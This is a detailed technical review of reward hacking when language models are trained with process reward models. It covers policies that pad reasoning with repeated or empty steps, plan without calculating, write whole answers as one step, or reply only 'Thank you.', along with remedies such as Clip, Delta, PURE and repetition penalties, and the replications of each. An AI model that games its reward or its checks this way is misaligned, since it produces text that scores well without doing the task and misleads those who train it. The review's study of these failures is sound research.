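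Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, studied a case where the reward did favour length. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on long reasoning by another model, then trained it with a reward of 1 for each correct answer and no other reward. Responses grew until they no longer fitted the model's context window, and accuracy collapsed. The reward collapsed too, so this was a training failure, not an exploit.

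To control the length, they replaced this with a single reward that depends on both correctness and length. If L is the length of the response and M is the maximum, the settings they used amount to:

- Correct answer: 1.5 + 0.5 × cos(πL / M)
- Wrong answer: −5 × (1 + cos(πL / M))
- Response that reaches the maximum: −10

A correct answer earns 2 if it is very short and almost 1 if it is nearly as long as allowed. A wrong answer earns −10 if it is very short and almost 0 if it is nearly as long as allowed. The aim was to make the model think for longer when it was likely to be wrong, but any extra text raises the reward for a wrong answer. With a limit of 14,336 tokens, a wrong answer of 3,584 tokens earns −8.5 and one of 10,752 tokens earns −1.5, even if the extra 7,168 tokens only repeat earlier text.

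The wrong-answer curve has the same shape as the right-answer curve but is ten times as steep. So extra text that has no effect on correctness still raises the expected reward, unless the policy already gets more than 10 out of 11 such questions right. Yeo and colleagues observed that, with enough training, the model lengthened its responses to hard questions by repeating itself. It also used the word "alternatively", which they took as a sign of a new approach, less often. The pressure to write longer responses was stronger when training accuracy was low.

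The remedy was itself a dense reward. A program detects any run of 40 tokens that has already appeared in the response and gives each token in the repeat a reward of −0.05. The length reward adds at most about 0.0011 per token, so the penalty is roughly 45 times as large. Accuracy improved on several benchmarks, and responses became shorter.

Applying the penalty at the repeated tokens worked better than applying a single penalty to the whole response. Discounting the penalty, so that it fell mainly on the tokens just before the repetition, also helped. Without discounting, 5,000 repeated tokens would add up to a penalty of 250, all of it counted against the sound reasoning that came earlier. With a discount factor of 0.99, the penalty counted against any one token cannot exceed about 5. In one comparison, accuracy on 500 MATH problems was 55.7% without discounting the penalty and 57.8% with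 a factor of 0.99. Discounting the reward for correctness by the same factor cut accuracy to 47.9%.

The penalty only catches exact repetition, so a policy can avoid it by rewording each copy. Varied one-word steps like those in the PRM experiment could also escape it. *Monitorable Chart Reasoning Agents via Verifiable Process Rewards* (2026) describes even simpler filler. Under a reward for length, its chart-reading model padded its reasoning with newlines or repeated identical steps. Without intervention, this could cause a collapse from which the model never recovered, although it was still maximising the reward. The remedy was to encourage longer reasoning gradually instead of from the first step of training.

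### Larger models

The direct evidence comes from small models. Gao and colleagues ran the unmodified step reward only on the 1.5-billion-parameter policy. Their 7-billion-parameter runs used either the success reward alone or a corrected step reward, and they acknowledge the lack of tests on larger models. The repeated critiques came from models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. DeepSeek trained models of up to 671 billion parameters but does not say at which size it tried PRMs. As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of the unmodified run on a model above 7 billion parameters.

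The incentive to add unnecessary steps doesn't depend on model size, but the outcome might. A larger PRM may score obvious nonsense closer to zero, which would stop the policy from writing emoji but not from adding correct, redundant steps. A larger policy may find those steps sooner, or write padding that looks more like real reasoning.

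## Do clipping and differencing stop step repetition?

After finding that plain step scores rewarded padding, Gao and colleagues designed two replacements, Clip and Delta, which limit the total reward a response can collect from its steps. Both kept training stable, but the resulting models were barely more accurate than one rewarded only for correct answers. Each rule also leaves a smaller incentive that a model could exploit.

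### The two rules on one solution

Clip subtracts a threshold η (eta) from each step score r and caps the result at zero:

Clip reward = min(r − η, 0)

Clipping gives a step zero reward if it scores above the threshold and a penalty equal to the shortfall if it scores below. Since no step earns a positive reward, adding steps can't raise the total.

Delta pays each step its own score minus the next step's score. In a solution with K steps, the rewards are:

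- Steps 1 to K − 2: r_k − r_(k+1)
- Step K − 1: its full score
- Step K: 0

The last step earns nothing because the reward for a correct answer already covers it. The intermediate scores cancel, so the total equals the first step's score.

The steps in a correct solution to the earlier pencil problem are 5 × 12 = 60, 60 − 14 = 46, 46 ÷ 2 = 23 and "The answer is 23". The padded version adds "Each friend gets 23 pencils" twice before the last step. The scores are invented, and η is 0.7.

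| Step | PRM score | Clip | Delta, original | Delta, padded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.6 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | −0.1 |
| First copy | 0.9 | 0 | – | 0 |
| Second copy | 0.9 | 0 | – | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total without copies | 3.25 | −0.1 | 0.9 | – |
| Total with copies | 5.05 | −0.1 | – | 0.9 |

Padding raises the raw total from 3.25 to 5.05 and doesn't change the Clip or Delta totals. If the policy padded with nonsense steps that score 0.2, each one would lower the Clip total by 0.5 and leave the Delta total unchanged. When Gao and colleagues applied both rules to solutions they had padded by hand, repetition didn't increase the return under either rule, and under Clip the return kept falling as the repeated part got longer.

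### What Clip still favours

Clip depends heavily on its threshold, η. PRM scores lie between 0 and 1, so with η = 0 every step gets zero reward and the policy trains on correct answers alone. With η = 1, almost every step gets a negative reward, and summing negative rewards favours solutions with fewer steps. Gao and colleagues wanted a value in between, at which most steps get zero and only weak ones get a negative reward. They don't report the value they used or how accuracy changes with it.

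Even a sensible threshold heavily penalizes attempts at hard problems. If a solution has six steps that each score 0.4, and η is 0.7, the total penalty is 1.8. A correct answer earned 5 in these experiments, so writing out the reasoning increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 36 percentage points over a quick guess. Merging the six steps into one with the same score cuts the penalty to 0.3. On easier problems the reward for a correct answer outweighs these penalties, which is probably why the policies in the experiment kept solving problems.

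Clip also lowers the return of sound steps that come before a bad one, because each step's return includes the penalties of all later steps.

### Delta's total is bounded, but its credit is local

Under Delta, the total reward is a poor guide to what the policy learns. A step's return leaves out earlier rewards. This omission matters under Delta because each step's reward depends on the next step's score, so a later choice can change an earlier reward.

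Gao and colleagues prove that, with differencing, the return for any step before the last is that step's own score (times the weight on dense rewards) plus the reward for the final answer. The last step's return is the final-answer reward alone. A hundred padding steps therefore no longer inflate the first step's return, which is a large improvement over summing the raw scores.

The proof also implies an incentive that Gao and colleagues don't discuss. After step 3 of the pencil solution, the policy can give its answer, for a return of 5, or repeat itself first, for a return of 0.9 + 5 = 5.9. Delta offsets the 0.9 by cutting step 3's reward from 0.8 to −0.1, but the policy has already written step 3, and that step's return is 5.8 either way. The update therefore favours copying over answering immediately, although both responses have the same total of 5.9. The incentive stays at 0.9 for each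 copy, whereas under the raw sum a copy's return also includes the rewards of every later copy. Gao and colleagues report step counts for the raw scores but only accuracy for Delta, so their results don't show whether Delta lengthened responses.

Applying Clip first and then Delta closes this gap. A repeated step that scores above the threshold has a clipped score of zero, so its return is the same as for ending the solution. A weak step is penalized by the amount it falls below the threshold, and this penalty doesn't lower the return of earlier steps.

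Delta resembles potential-based shaping but lacks its guarantee that the best policy stays the same. After the intermediate terms cancel, shaping leaves a term that depends only on the prompt, whereas Delta leaves the score of the first step, which the policy controls. An opening step that scores 0.95 instead of 0.7 adds 0.25 to the total, as much as a 5-point gain in accuracy. A one-step answer can't collect this bonus, because the last step earns nothing. The best policy under Delta might therefore open with a safe remark that it would otherwise leave out.

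### The experiment on MATH

Gao and colleagues tested the rules on the same 1.5-billion-parameter policy that had learned to write emoji under the raw scores. All the trained policies in the table also received the reward for correct answers. Greedy accuracy is measured by always taking the most likely next token, and sampled accuracy by drawing tokens according to the policy's probabilities. The accuracies for Clip and Delta are from the end of training, after five passes through the data. For the raw and normalised scores, the table gives the pass at which accuracy was measured.

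| Dense reward | Greedy accuracy (%) | Sampled accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained model | 24.90 | 16.79 |
| None (correct answers only) | 30.58 | 27.05 |
| Raw step scores, pass 1 | 11.16 | 14.68 |
| Normalised step scores, pass 2 | 29.66 | 27.14 |
| Normalised step scores, pass 5 | 12.36 | 12.84 |
| Clip | 30.30 | 28.40 |
| Delta | 30.68 | 27.96 |
| Clip, then Delta | 31.44 | 28.20 |

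Both rules prevented the collapse, which is the clearest result. The gain over training on correct answers alone was much smaller. On greedy accuracy, Clip was slightly worse, Delta was 0.1 points better, and the two combined were 0.86 points better.

A gap of that size could be noise. MATH's standard test set has 5,000 problems, so a score near 31% has a standard error of about 0.65 points, not counting variation between training runs. Gao and colleagues also varied how they filled a batch of 8,192 solutions when training on correct answers alone. The policy reached 30.12% with one solution per question and 30.66%, about the same as Delta's score, with four.

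For their larger models, the researchers compared only the combined rule with the reward for correct answers, so these runs can't show whether it prevented an exploit. The MATH results for the three 7-billion-parameter models were:

| Model | Greedy, before training | Greedy, correct answers only | Greedy, with Clip and Delta | Sampled, correct answers only | Sampled, with Clip and Delta |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
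| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 57.54 | 60.14 | 60.54 | 56.39 | 58.17 |
| Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct | 75.30 | 76.42 | 76.00 | 73.12 | 74.09 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 83.30 | 83.16 | 83.38 | 79.95 | 81.22 |

Greedy accuracy changed by +0.40, −0.42 and +0.22 points on the three models. Sampled accuracy improved on all three, by 1.0 to 1.8 points, and also on the three 1.5-billion-parameter models. This consistency makes the sampled gain more believable than the greedy one. But a policy can raise its sampled accuracy just by becoming less random, without solving any new problems. The chance of at least one correct answer in 16 attempts, which Gao and colleagues treat as a rough ceiling on what a model can do, hardly changed, falling by 0.2 points on the first model and rising by 0.4 and 0.1 on the others.

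### Paying for the change in the chance of success

The step reward in *Rewarding Progress* uses a difference that runs the other way. Delta subtracts the score of the next step, whereas this method subtracts the score of the text before the step:

progress = (chance of success after the step) − (chance of success before it)

A step's progress is the change it makes in the chance that a separate model, the prover, succeeds. The trainer credits each step with the expected final outcome plus α times that step's progress, and leaves out the progress of later steps. If it included later progress, the intermediate chances would cancel, leaving the final outcome minus the chance before the step, which adds nothing to the outcome reward.

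The progress term depends heavily on the choice of prover. If the prover is the policy itself, the term repeats what the trainer's advantage already measures, and the update is the same as with outcome rewards alone. A very strong prover can recover from almost any step, so progress is always close to zero. The paper suggests starting with a prover that makes a few attempts with the policy and keeps the best. If a step raises the policy's chance of success from 5% to 15%, the chance for a prover with four attempts rises from about 19% to 48%, so the progress reward is 0.29 instead of 0.10. If a step raises the policy's chance from 50% to 60%, the same prover goes from 94% to 97%, and the reward is only 0.04.

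The researchers tested how prover strength affects training on a toy task where they could compute the chances of success almost exactly. A small network had to write a ten-token sequence containing a hidden five-token pattern. With progress rewards from a medium-strength prover, it reached 100% accuracy in 350 iterations, using about a tenth of the samples it needed with outcome rewards. Provers that were too weak or too strong gave no benefit.

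In the full experiment, the researchers fine-tuned two of Google's Gemma models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, on MATH. They then trained a scorer on more than 300,000 partial solutions, with 20 sampled continuations for each, and kept it fixed during reinforcement learning. Accuracy improved by 11% on the smaller model and 15% on the larger one. Both gains were over 7% more than with outcome rewards alone, and the smaller model needed about a sixth as many samples.

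These gains are far larger than those from Clip and Delta, but the studies differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to the reward rule. They used different models and algorithms. The Gemma runs also tuned α on a validation set and limited responses to 512 tokens, which leaves little room for padding. The baseline is unclear too, because it is described in the text as a learned outcome model, while the formula uses an exact check of the answer.

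*Rewarding Progress* reports a failure closely related to Delta. When the reward for a step was the prover's chance of success after it, without subtracting the chance before it, the policy learned to begin every answer with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM" and continue in capital letters, often to a wrong answer. For example, it answered 104,005 instead of 12,650 when asked how many four-person committees a club of 25 can form. The opening line earned a positive reward because the prover could still solve the problem after it. The policy never recovered better solutions across several runs.

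Delta gives a step almost the same credit. Gao and colleagues labelled steps by sampling continuations from a larger model, so their PRM's score approximates a prover's chance of success. Delta gives each step that score plus the reward for the answer. The Delta runs may have ended differently from the main Gemma runs because they weighted the process term at one fifth of the outcome, while the Gemma runs weighted it at three to five times the outcome.

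In theory, subtracting the earlier chance doesn't change what the reward favours, because that chance acts as a baseline. *Rewarding Progress* notes that the two rewards would be equivalent if the trainer could see every possible next step. In practice the trainer sees only a few samples, and the subtraction helps because an empty step no longer looks good on them.

An empty step earns zero, but zero can still be better than the policy's average. Suppose the prover would succeed 80% of the time from the current point, and the policy's next real step lowers this to 70% on average because it sometimes makes a mistake. A copied step keeps it at 80%, so it scores 0.1 higher than the policy's usual step, and training favours stalling. If the prover is weaker than the policy, the effect reverses, because the policy's typical step raises the prover's chance of success. This may partly explain why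 the weaker of two provers worked best for both Gemma models. The policies soon overtook both provers during training and kept improving.

### Later tests

Surveys now list Clip and Delta as standard remedies. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists them alongside worst-step scoring. Pan and colleagues describe Delta as a limit on the change in reward between adjacent steps, which is slightly wrong because Delta gives the full change as reward and limits only the total. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published an independent replication of the original experiment.

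*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) contains the closest test of Delta's local credit. Its method credits each step with its own PRM score, without adding later scores, but only when every sampled response to a prompt is wrong and GRPO would otherwise learn nothing. The researchers trained a policy with each of several PRMs on 8,000 mathematics prompts and tested it on six benchmarks. A PRM trained on step labels left the policy worse than before training. Three others gave worse average results than GRPO without a PRM. Only the paper's own PRM gave a substantial improvement, with results averaging 2.1% above those from a strong public PRM. Local credit limits the reward a policy can get from padding, but the policy still learns any errors in the PRM's scores.

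*PRPO* (2026) also combines normalised PRM scores with an outcome signal for each response, and reports consistent gains over both GRPO and averaged PRM scores. It suggests that training on process rewards alone may collapse, but describes its proof as incomplete.

The order of clipping and differencing also matters. Gao and colleagues clip first, so the clipped scores still cancel. *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which trains agents to complete tasks over many turns, takes the difference first and then caps it, and for this reason does not claim that the best policy stays the same. Suppose the cap is 0.3 for both losses and gains. A turn that undoes work worth 0.9 loses only 0.3, and three turns that each repair a third of the damage gain 0.9 in total. An agent could repeat this cycle for a net gain of 0.6 each time.

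The researchers didn't see agents doing this. Turns with negative credit were rare in the recorded data, at 0.4% in simulated household tasks and 3.3% to 5% in a simulated online shop. But in one comparison on the shopping task with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the uncapped version performed best, so the cap may not have been worth the loss of exact cancellation.

Progress rewards also can't start learning when the policy never solves the task, though they can speed up learning that has already begun. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) tested them on a task where the starting model never succeeded. Every sampled continuation failed, so the estimated chance of success was zero before and after every step, and no step earned a reward. The policy still scored zero after about five times as many iterations as the outcome-only baseline, and sampling the continuations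 made each iteration about five times slower. When the starting model succeeded about 20% of the time, every method solved the task.

Estimating progress can take less computation for search agents. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026) describes a method called IGPO, which measures the model's probability of generating the known correct answer after each turn and rewards the increase in the logarithm of that probability. An increase from 1% to 10% therefore earns the same reward as an increase from 10% to 100%.

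*CIGPO* (2026) added up rewards of this kind in each of 3,972 recorded runs. The average total was 4.06 for runs that ended in a correct answer, 2.10 for runs that ended in a wrong answer, and 2.97 for runs whose final answer broke the required format. The runs with an invalid format also took more turns than the wrong ones (2.0 against 1.3). An agent can thus earn much of the progress reward without giving a usable answer, and the paper proposes withholding that reward from runs with an invalid format.

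## Does judging a solution by its worst step stop the exploits?

Clip and Delta change the step rewards before summing them. Cheng and colleagues' method, PURE ("process supervised reinforcement learning"), instead gives a response the score of its worst step, so adding steps can't raise the reward. In their runs, this prevented the early collapse that summed scores caused, but every policy they trained on step scores alone eventually learned to write empty or irrelevant replies. Supplying the answers to a tenth of the problems prevented such replies in their experiments, but not in a later replication.

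### Credit stops at the worst step

When people use a PRM to choose among finished solutions, they usually rate each solution by its lowest step score. Cheng and colleagues wanted training to aim at the same quantity. If the worst step in a response scores r_w, the return is:

- r_w for every step up to and including the worst one
- 0 for every later step

Earlier steps share the worst step's score because they led the policy to write it. Later steps get nothing because they don't affect the minimum.

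PURE approximates this rule by reweighting the step scores before the trainer adds them up. In a response with n steps, step i gets the weight

exp(−r_i / T) / (exp(−r_1 / T) + … + exp(−r_n / T))

and its reward is its score times this weight. The weights add up to 1, and the lowest score gets the largest weight. The temperature T sets how unequal they are. At the value used in training, 0.1, a step that scores 0.1 above the worst one gets about 37% of its weight, and a step that scores 0.5 above it gets less than 1%.

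The table shows both rules applied to a solution that Cheng and colleagues recorded during training, for a problem about rotating one complex number around another. Steps 1 to 3 plan the solution and steps 4 to 9 carry it out. The PRM gave negative scores to steps it classified as wrong, the first of which is step 5. The returns leave out the baseline and the KL penalty.

| Step | PRM score | Return, summed scores | Return, exact worst-step rule | Return, PURE at T = 0.1 |
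| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (plan) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.70 | −0.66 |
| 2 (plan) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.70 | −0.66 |
| 3 (plan) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.70 | −0.66 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.70 | −0.66 |
| 5 (first mistake) | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.70 | −0.66 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.70 | −0.58 |
| 7 (worst step) | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.70 | −0.58 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | 0 | −0.01 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0 | −0.01 |

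Summing the step rewards gives the three planning steps positive returns and all six calculation steps negative ones. A policy can respond by planning and never calculating. PURE makes the whole solution less likely, just as a reward for correct answers would.

PURE's credit is also coarser than the term "dense reward" suggests. Steps 1 to 5 all get −0.66, so the sound planning is penalised as much as the first mistake. Cheng and colleagues' illustration penalises step 5 most, but it uses T = 1, ten times their training temperature. Better responses that contain the same sound early steps can still offset the penalty on those steps, as they do under an outcome reward. *PRPO* criticises PURE for discarding the information in the higher scores.

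The local credit has a gap similar to Delta's. A later step can change the weight of an earlier one, but its own return doesn't include that change. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and a response already has steps at 0.9 and 0.2. A good third step scoring 0.9 gets a return of about 0.001. A bad one scoring 0.1 becomes the new worst step and gets about 0.07, so the update favours the bad step. Negative scores for wrong steps largely remove this problem, because a new worst step then gets a negative return. The scores in the table are negative for wrong steps, whereas *PRPO* describes scores from 0 to 1 in its reimplementation of PURE. Neither paper tests whether the difference matters.

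### Collapse at step 25, and again at step 270

Cheng and colleagues built their PRM from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, and trained it on the human step labels in PRM800K. Using it to choose among 1,024 sampled answers to each MATH question raised accuracy to 62.6%, from 42.4% for a single sample.

They then trained three policies on about 8,000 MATH problems from the three hardest of the benchmark's five levels. Each update used 64 problems with eight responses each. One set of runs used only PRM scores, and another used only a reward of 1 for each correct answer. A third set used PRM scores on every problem and added the answer reward for a random tenth of them, about 800 problems.

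With summed scores, Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at step 25, whether or not it also received answer rewards. By step 80, its average accuracy on five benchmarks had dropped to about 30%, from 39.5% before training. With the worst-step rule, training remained stable for more than 200 steps.

Exploitation returned at step 270 with PRM scores alone. The process reward rose while the share of correct answers, which the trainer recorded but did not use, fell sharply. The same happened in every run that relied only on the PRM. The mixed run stayed stable and reached the highest average accuracy.

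The PRM runs needed only about 30% as many updates as the answer-only run to reach the same accuracy on 500 MATH problems. But update counts can mislead because some updates take longer than others. In a study by Singh and colleagues, a dense reward that led by 1.5 points at equal updates was 7.8 points behind at equal training time. That reward needed many sampled continuations, whereas PURE only has to run a PRM over finished responses, which takes much less compute, though still a substantial amount. In *PRPO*'s timing test with a 7-billion-parameter PRM, each update took 80.8 seconds instead of 46.8, and the PRM used eight GPUs in addition to the eight used for training. At those rates, 30% of the updates would take about half the time but roughly the same number of GPU-hours.

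### How much accuracy the method added

In the headline result, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 53.3% across five benchmarks when trained with the mixed reward and 48.3% with answer rewards alone. Most of that gap comes from AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems on which the two policies scored 82.5% (33 correct) and 60.0% (24 correct). A score near 65% on 40 problems has a standard error of about 7.5 points. The table shows the averages with and without AMC23.

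| Policy | Answers only, five benchmarks | Mixed, five benchmarks | Answers only, without AMC23 | Mixed, without AMC23 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.8 | 47.6 | 41.0 | 44.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 48.3 | 53.3 | 45.3 | 46.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 40.6 | 43.3 | 37.0 | 40.4 |

Without AMC23, the mixed reward's advantage on the model that Cheng and colleagues emphasise shrinks from 5 points to less than 1. It stays above 3 points on the other two models, so they are better evidence for the mixed reward.

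The evidence of a gain is weaker for PRM scores alone. Cheng and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 49.3% when trained with this reward, one point more than with answer rewards. But the five scores they list average 48.3%, the same as for answer rewards, so either the average or one of the scores is a misprint. PRM scores alone did 1.8 points better than answer rewards alone on Qwen2.5-7B and 0.3 points worse on the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

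All these figures come from the best checkpoint of each run. The trainer saved a checkpoint every 50 steps, and picking the best of ten or more raises scores on small benchmarks by chance. It also hides the late collapse, because if a policy stopped solving problems at step 270, its score comes from an earlier checkpoint. Someone training without known answers would need another way to tell when to stop.

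The choice of temperature is also less well supported than it looks. In a test on Qwen2.5-7B with the mixed reward, T = 0.1 averaged 45.6%, while 0.01 and 1 both averaged 42.8%. But all five scores listed for T = 0.1 are identical to the main results for PRM scores alone, so that row may come from a run with a different reward.

### Three exploits

The first exploit is planning without solving. Asked for the value of 1/cos²10° + 1/sin²20° + 1/sin²40°, which is 12, one policy wrote seven steps describing which identities to use. In the last step, it said it would add the results, but it had not calculated any. Each step was reasonable, so the PRM scored it well, and summing the step scores gave planning a higher reward than risking a wrong calculation. Pan and colleagues write that PURE "solves" this kind of bias, in which good steps make up for bad ones. The claim is fair for this exploit,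 but the other two appeared under the worst-step rule.

The second exploit is to write the whole response as one step. PURE treats a blank line as the end of a step, so a policy can do this by never leaving a blank line. In one example, the policy had to find the median of a triangle with sides 34, 34 and 32. It put two corners in places that didn't fit those lengths, wrote the whole solution without a blank line and answered √545, or about 23.3, instead of 30.

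Cheng and colleagues trace this to their per-step baseline, which they replaced with a token-level one. For each problem, the new baseline sums the returns at every token of the other responses and divides by the maximum response length instead of the actual length, so the amount subtracted doesn't depend on a response's length or number of steps.

The third exploit is to write almost nothing, such as "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or an empty reply. The worst-step rule favours such replies whenever the PRM scores them highly. The PRM does so because a polite remark contains no mathematical error and, since the PRM processes text from left to right, its score can't reflect that no solution follows.

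Cheng and colleagues call this exploit inevitable with current PRMs because of that left-to-right design. This is probably too strong. A left-to-right model has read the whole reply by the end, so a PRM could also score the decision to stop there, though theirs scores only the steps. An answer reward covers this case because "Thank you." never matches the known answer. They also suggest using PRMs that write an assessment before scoring.

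### Long answers that repeat themselves and still count as correct

The mixed reward can fail too. In one run on Qwen2.5-7B, Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the process rewards, and accuracy and reward collapsed at training step 365.

To find the cause, they tracked how repetitive the responses were. For every pair of positions in a response, their repetition score measures how far the text starting at one position matches the text starting at the other. Repetitive text has many long matches. They counted a response as highly repetitive if it scored above 0.2.

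Until step 360, wrong responses were longer and more repetitive than right ones, and training carried on normally. At step 361, for the first time, some responses that the verifier had marked correct were highly repetitive or reached the 8,192-token limit. Over the next 20 steps, such responses became much more common among right and wrong answers alike. The trainer made one update per step, and the policy collapsed within five updates of the first such responses. Cheng and colleagues conclude that rewarding these responses caused the collapse.

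The timing fits this explanation, but their follow-up test doesn't confirm it. When they gave highly repetitive correct responses a reward of 0 instead of 1, training still collapsed. They suggest that the policy switched to rewording its repetitions, which the score misses because it is based on exact matches. Alternatively, the answer rewards may not have been the main cause, since only about 50 of the 512 responses in each update came from problems with known answers, while the doubled process rewards applied to all 512. The worst-step rule doesn't penalise repeating a sound step, so it doesn't stop repetition once it starts.

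### What happened when others tried it

The most direct replication is in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* by Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026). They ran Cheng and colleagues' code on the same three policies, with three random seeds for each setting, but used two PRMs they had built from a 14-billion-parameter general model. They trained one on the human labels in PRM800K. They trained the other on the same solutions without the labels, to predict where the general model itself would place the first mistake.

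The policies exploited the PRM trained on human labels in every setting, including those where a tenth of the problems had known answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed in fewer than 50 updates, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model collapsed after several hundred. The policies ended up writing empty or very short replies, which earned a reward of about 0.65. In one run, the smallest model collapsed earlier with known answers than without them.

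Both groups used the same learning rate for the mixed reward, so the rate can't explain why that reward failed here. For PRM scores alone, Gadetsky and colleagues used twice the rate that Cheng and colleagues did, which may have hastened those collapses. The main remaining difference is the PRM. Known answers may therefore be enough to prevent exploits of one PRM but not of another trained on the same labels. The share or weight of known answers may also matter, which Gadetsky and colleagues suggest but did not test.

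The PRM trained without labels did much better. Both Qwen2.5-Math policies completed training on its scores alone with no sign of exploitation. They averaged 54.3% and 47.3% across three benchmarks, compared with 52.6% and 43.2% for answer rewards alone. Adding known answers for a tenth of the problems changed these averages by at most about 0.2 points. These runs are the best evidence that the worst-step rule can work without known answers.

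Qwen2.5-7B still learned an exploit around the hundredth update. When prompted for the sum of the solutions to |2n − 7| = 3, it stated that the absolute value gives two cases, wrote both equations and stopped. The PRM scored this reply 0.99. The step is correct, and the PRM again could not detect that the solution ended there.

Gadetsky and colleagues also trained a third PRM by the ordinary method, using labels the second one had produced. The empty replies disappeared, so the labels seem to matter more for that exploit than the left-to-right design. Instead, the policy wrote its whole solution as one long step. The code already had the corrected baseline, so the original baseline can't be the only cause of this exploit. The worst-step rule also favours fewer steps.

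*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) used Cheng and colleagues' own PRM to train Qwen3-1.7B-Base without known answers. Accuracy on MATH rose from 53.1% to 55.2% by step 20, then fell to zero by about step 40. The description of the experiment leaves out how the step scores were combined, so this is weaker evidence about the worst-step rule. The learning rate was also six times what Cheng and colleagues used for PRM scores alone, which could explain why accuracy collapsed so quickly. Still, a PRM that worked for 270 steps in one setup failed within about 40 in another.

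When *PRPO* reimplemented PURE, the worst-step rule did about as well as averaging step scores. On 500 MATH problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy scored 64.2% with PURE, 64.0% with the average step score added to the outcome reward, and 61.2% with the outcome reward alone. The 7-billion-parameter policy scored 71.4%, 71.0% and 69.8%, respectively. With a standard error of about 2 points, even the gains over the outcome reward are uncertain. The runs also stopped early, so they would not show a late collapse. In a separate run on PRM scores alone, without the worst-step rule, responses shrank to short, meaningless strings.

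*Beyond Correctness* (2025) found that averaging step scores did harm even when every problem had an outcome reward. Policies trained from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had an average accuracy of 37.2% with outcome rewards alone and 35.3% when averaged step scores were added. The policy's choice of next token quickly became almost deterministic, which the paper describes as severe reward hacking.

The clearest comparison of the two rules comes from Fan, Pu and colleagues (2026), who in *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers* trained Llama-3.1-8B on multiple-choice medical questions without using the answers. A medical PRM scored each step, and the reward was either the lowest score or the average, with all other settings the same. Using the lowest score raised accuracy on one set of exam questions by 8.5 points. With the average, the reward climbed to nearly 1.0, but accuracy ended 0.9 points below the untrained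 model. The lowest-score reward levelled off at about 0.73 to 0.75, so the policy never learned to satisfy the PRM completely.

Fan and colleagues give every token in a response the same reward, the response's lowest step score, whereas PURE ends the credit at the worst step. Their success therefore supports judging by the worst step but does not show whether PURE's way of dividing the credit works. They also give zero reward to any response without a readable answer, because a policy could otherwise earn high scores for reasoning that never reaches one. This check doesn't require knowing the correct answer, and it rules out replies such as "Thank you.", but a policy can pass it by choosing any of the listed options.

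## Can a better step scorer remove the exploits?

When Gadetsky and colleagues kept the worst-step rule but changed the PRM, the exploit changed too. So the exploit depends partly on the scorer, and a better scorer should stop rewarding text that the old one overrates. But even a scorer that measured correctness perfectly would give the top score to a correct but unnecessary step, so the way the trainer combines the scores still matters.

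### How step scores respond to edits

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, tested public PRMs from two developers, Qwen and Skywork. They took solutions from ProcessBench, a benchmark in which human experts marked the first wrong step, and had GPT-4o edit them. Four kinds of edit left the reasoning intact, and the other four broke it or changed the question. The table gives the average change in score for a 7-billion-parameter PRM from each developer, where scores range from 0 to 1.

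| Edit | Qwen | Skywork |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reword the solution | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Make it wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Make it terser | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reorder within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Attach a different question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Change the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Add an unfounded assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Changing the style barely moved either PRM's scores. The other edits should have removed most of a solution's score, but only some did. Skywork's PRM lowered the score by just 0.15 for an unfounded assumption. Qwen's lowered it by only 0.07 when the question was missing, although that is defensible for a model trained to find wrong steps, since 3 + 3 = 6 is right whatever the question.

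Tiwari and colleagues conclude that PRMs mainly detect fluent text and do little to verify reasoning, but their edits don't support a conclusion that strong. A reworded solution is still fluent, so its score would stay the same under either a fluency detector or a real checker. A pure fluency detector also would not have lowered the score by 0.85 when the numbers in the question stopped matching the solution. According to the paper's text, Skywork's PRM typically cuts the score by about 0.8 when the question is the wrong one, while the score from Qwen's barely changes. This conflicts with the paper's average changes, which are −0.20 for Skywork and −0.32 for Qwen. The safer conclusion is that both scorers miss some errors.

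### Training on the scores alone

The same researchers then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO, using a PRM's score as the only reward. The problems came from the 2024 AIME, a hard American school competition with 30 problems a year. With Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter PRM, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3–4%, or about one problem in 30. With Qwen's PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy answered every problem with only the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

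That sentence contains no mistake, so a scorer that looks for mistakes finds nothing to penalize. "Thank you." went unpenalized under PURE for the same reason. More accurate judgements of correctness would not fix this.

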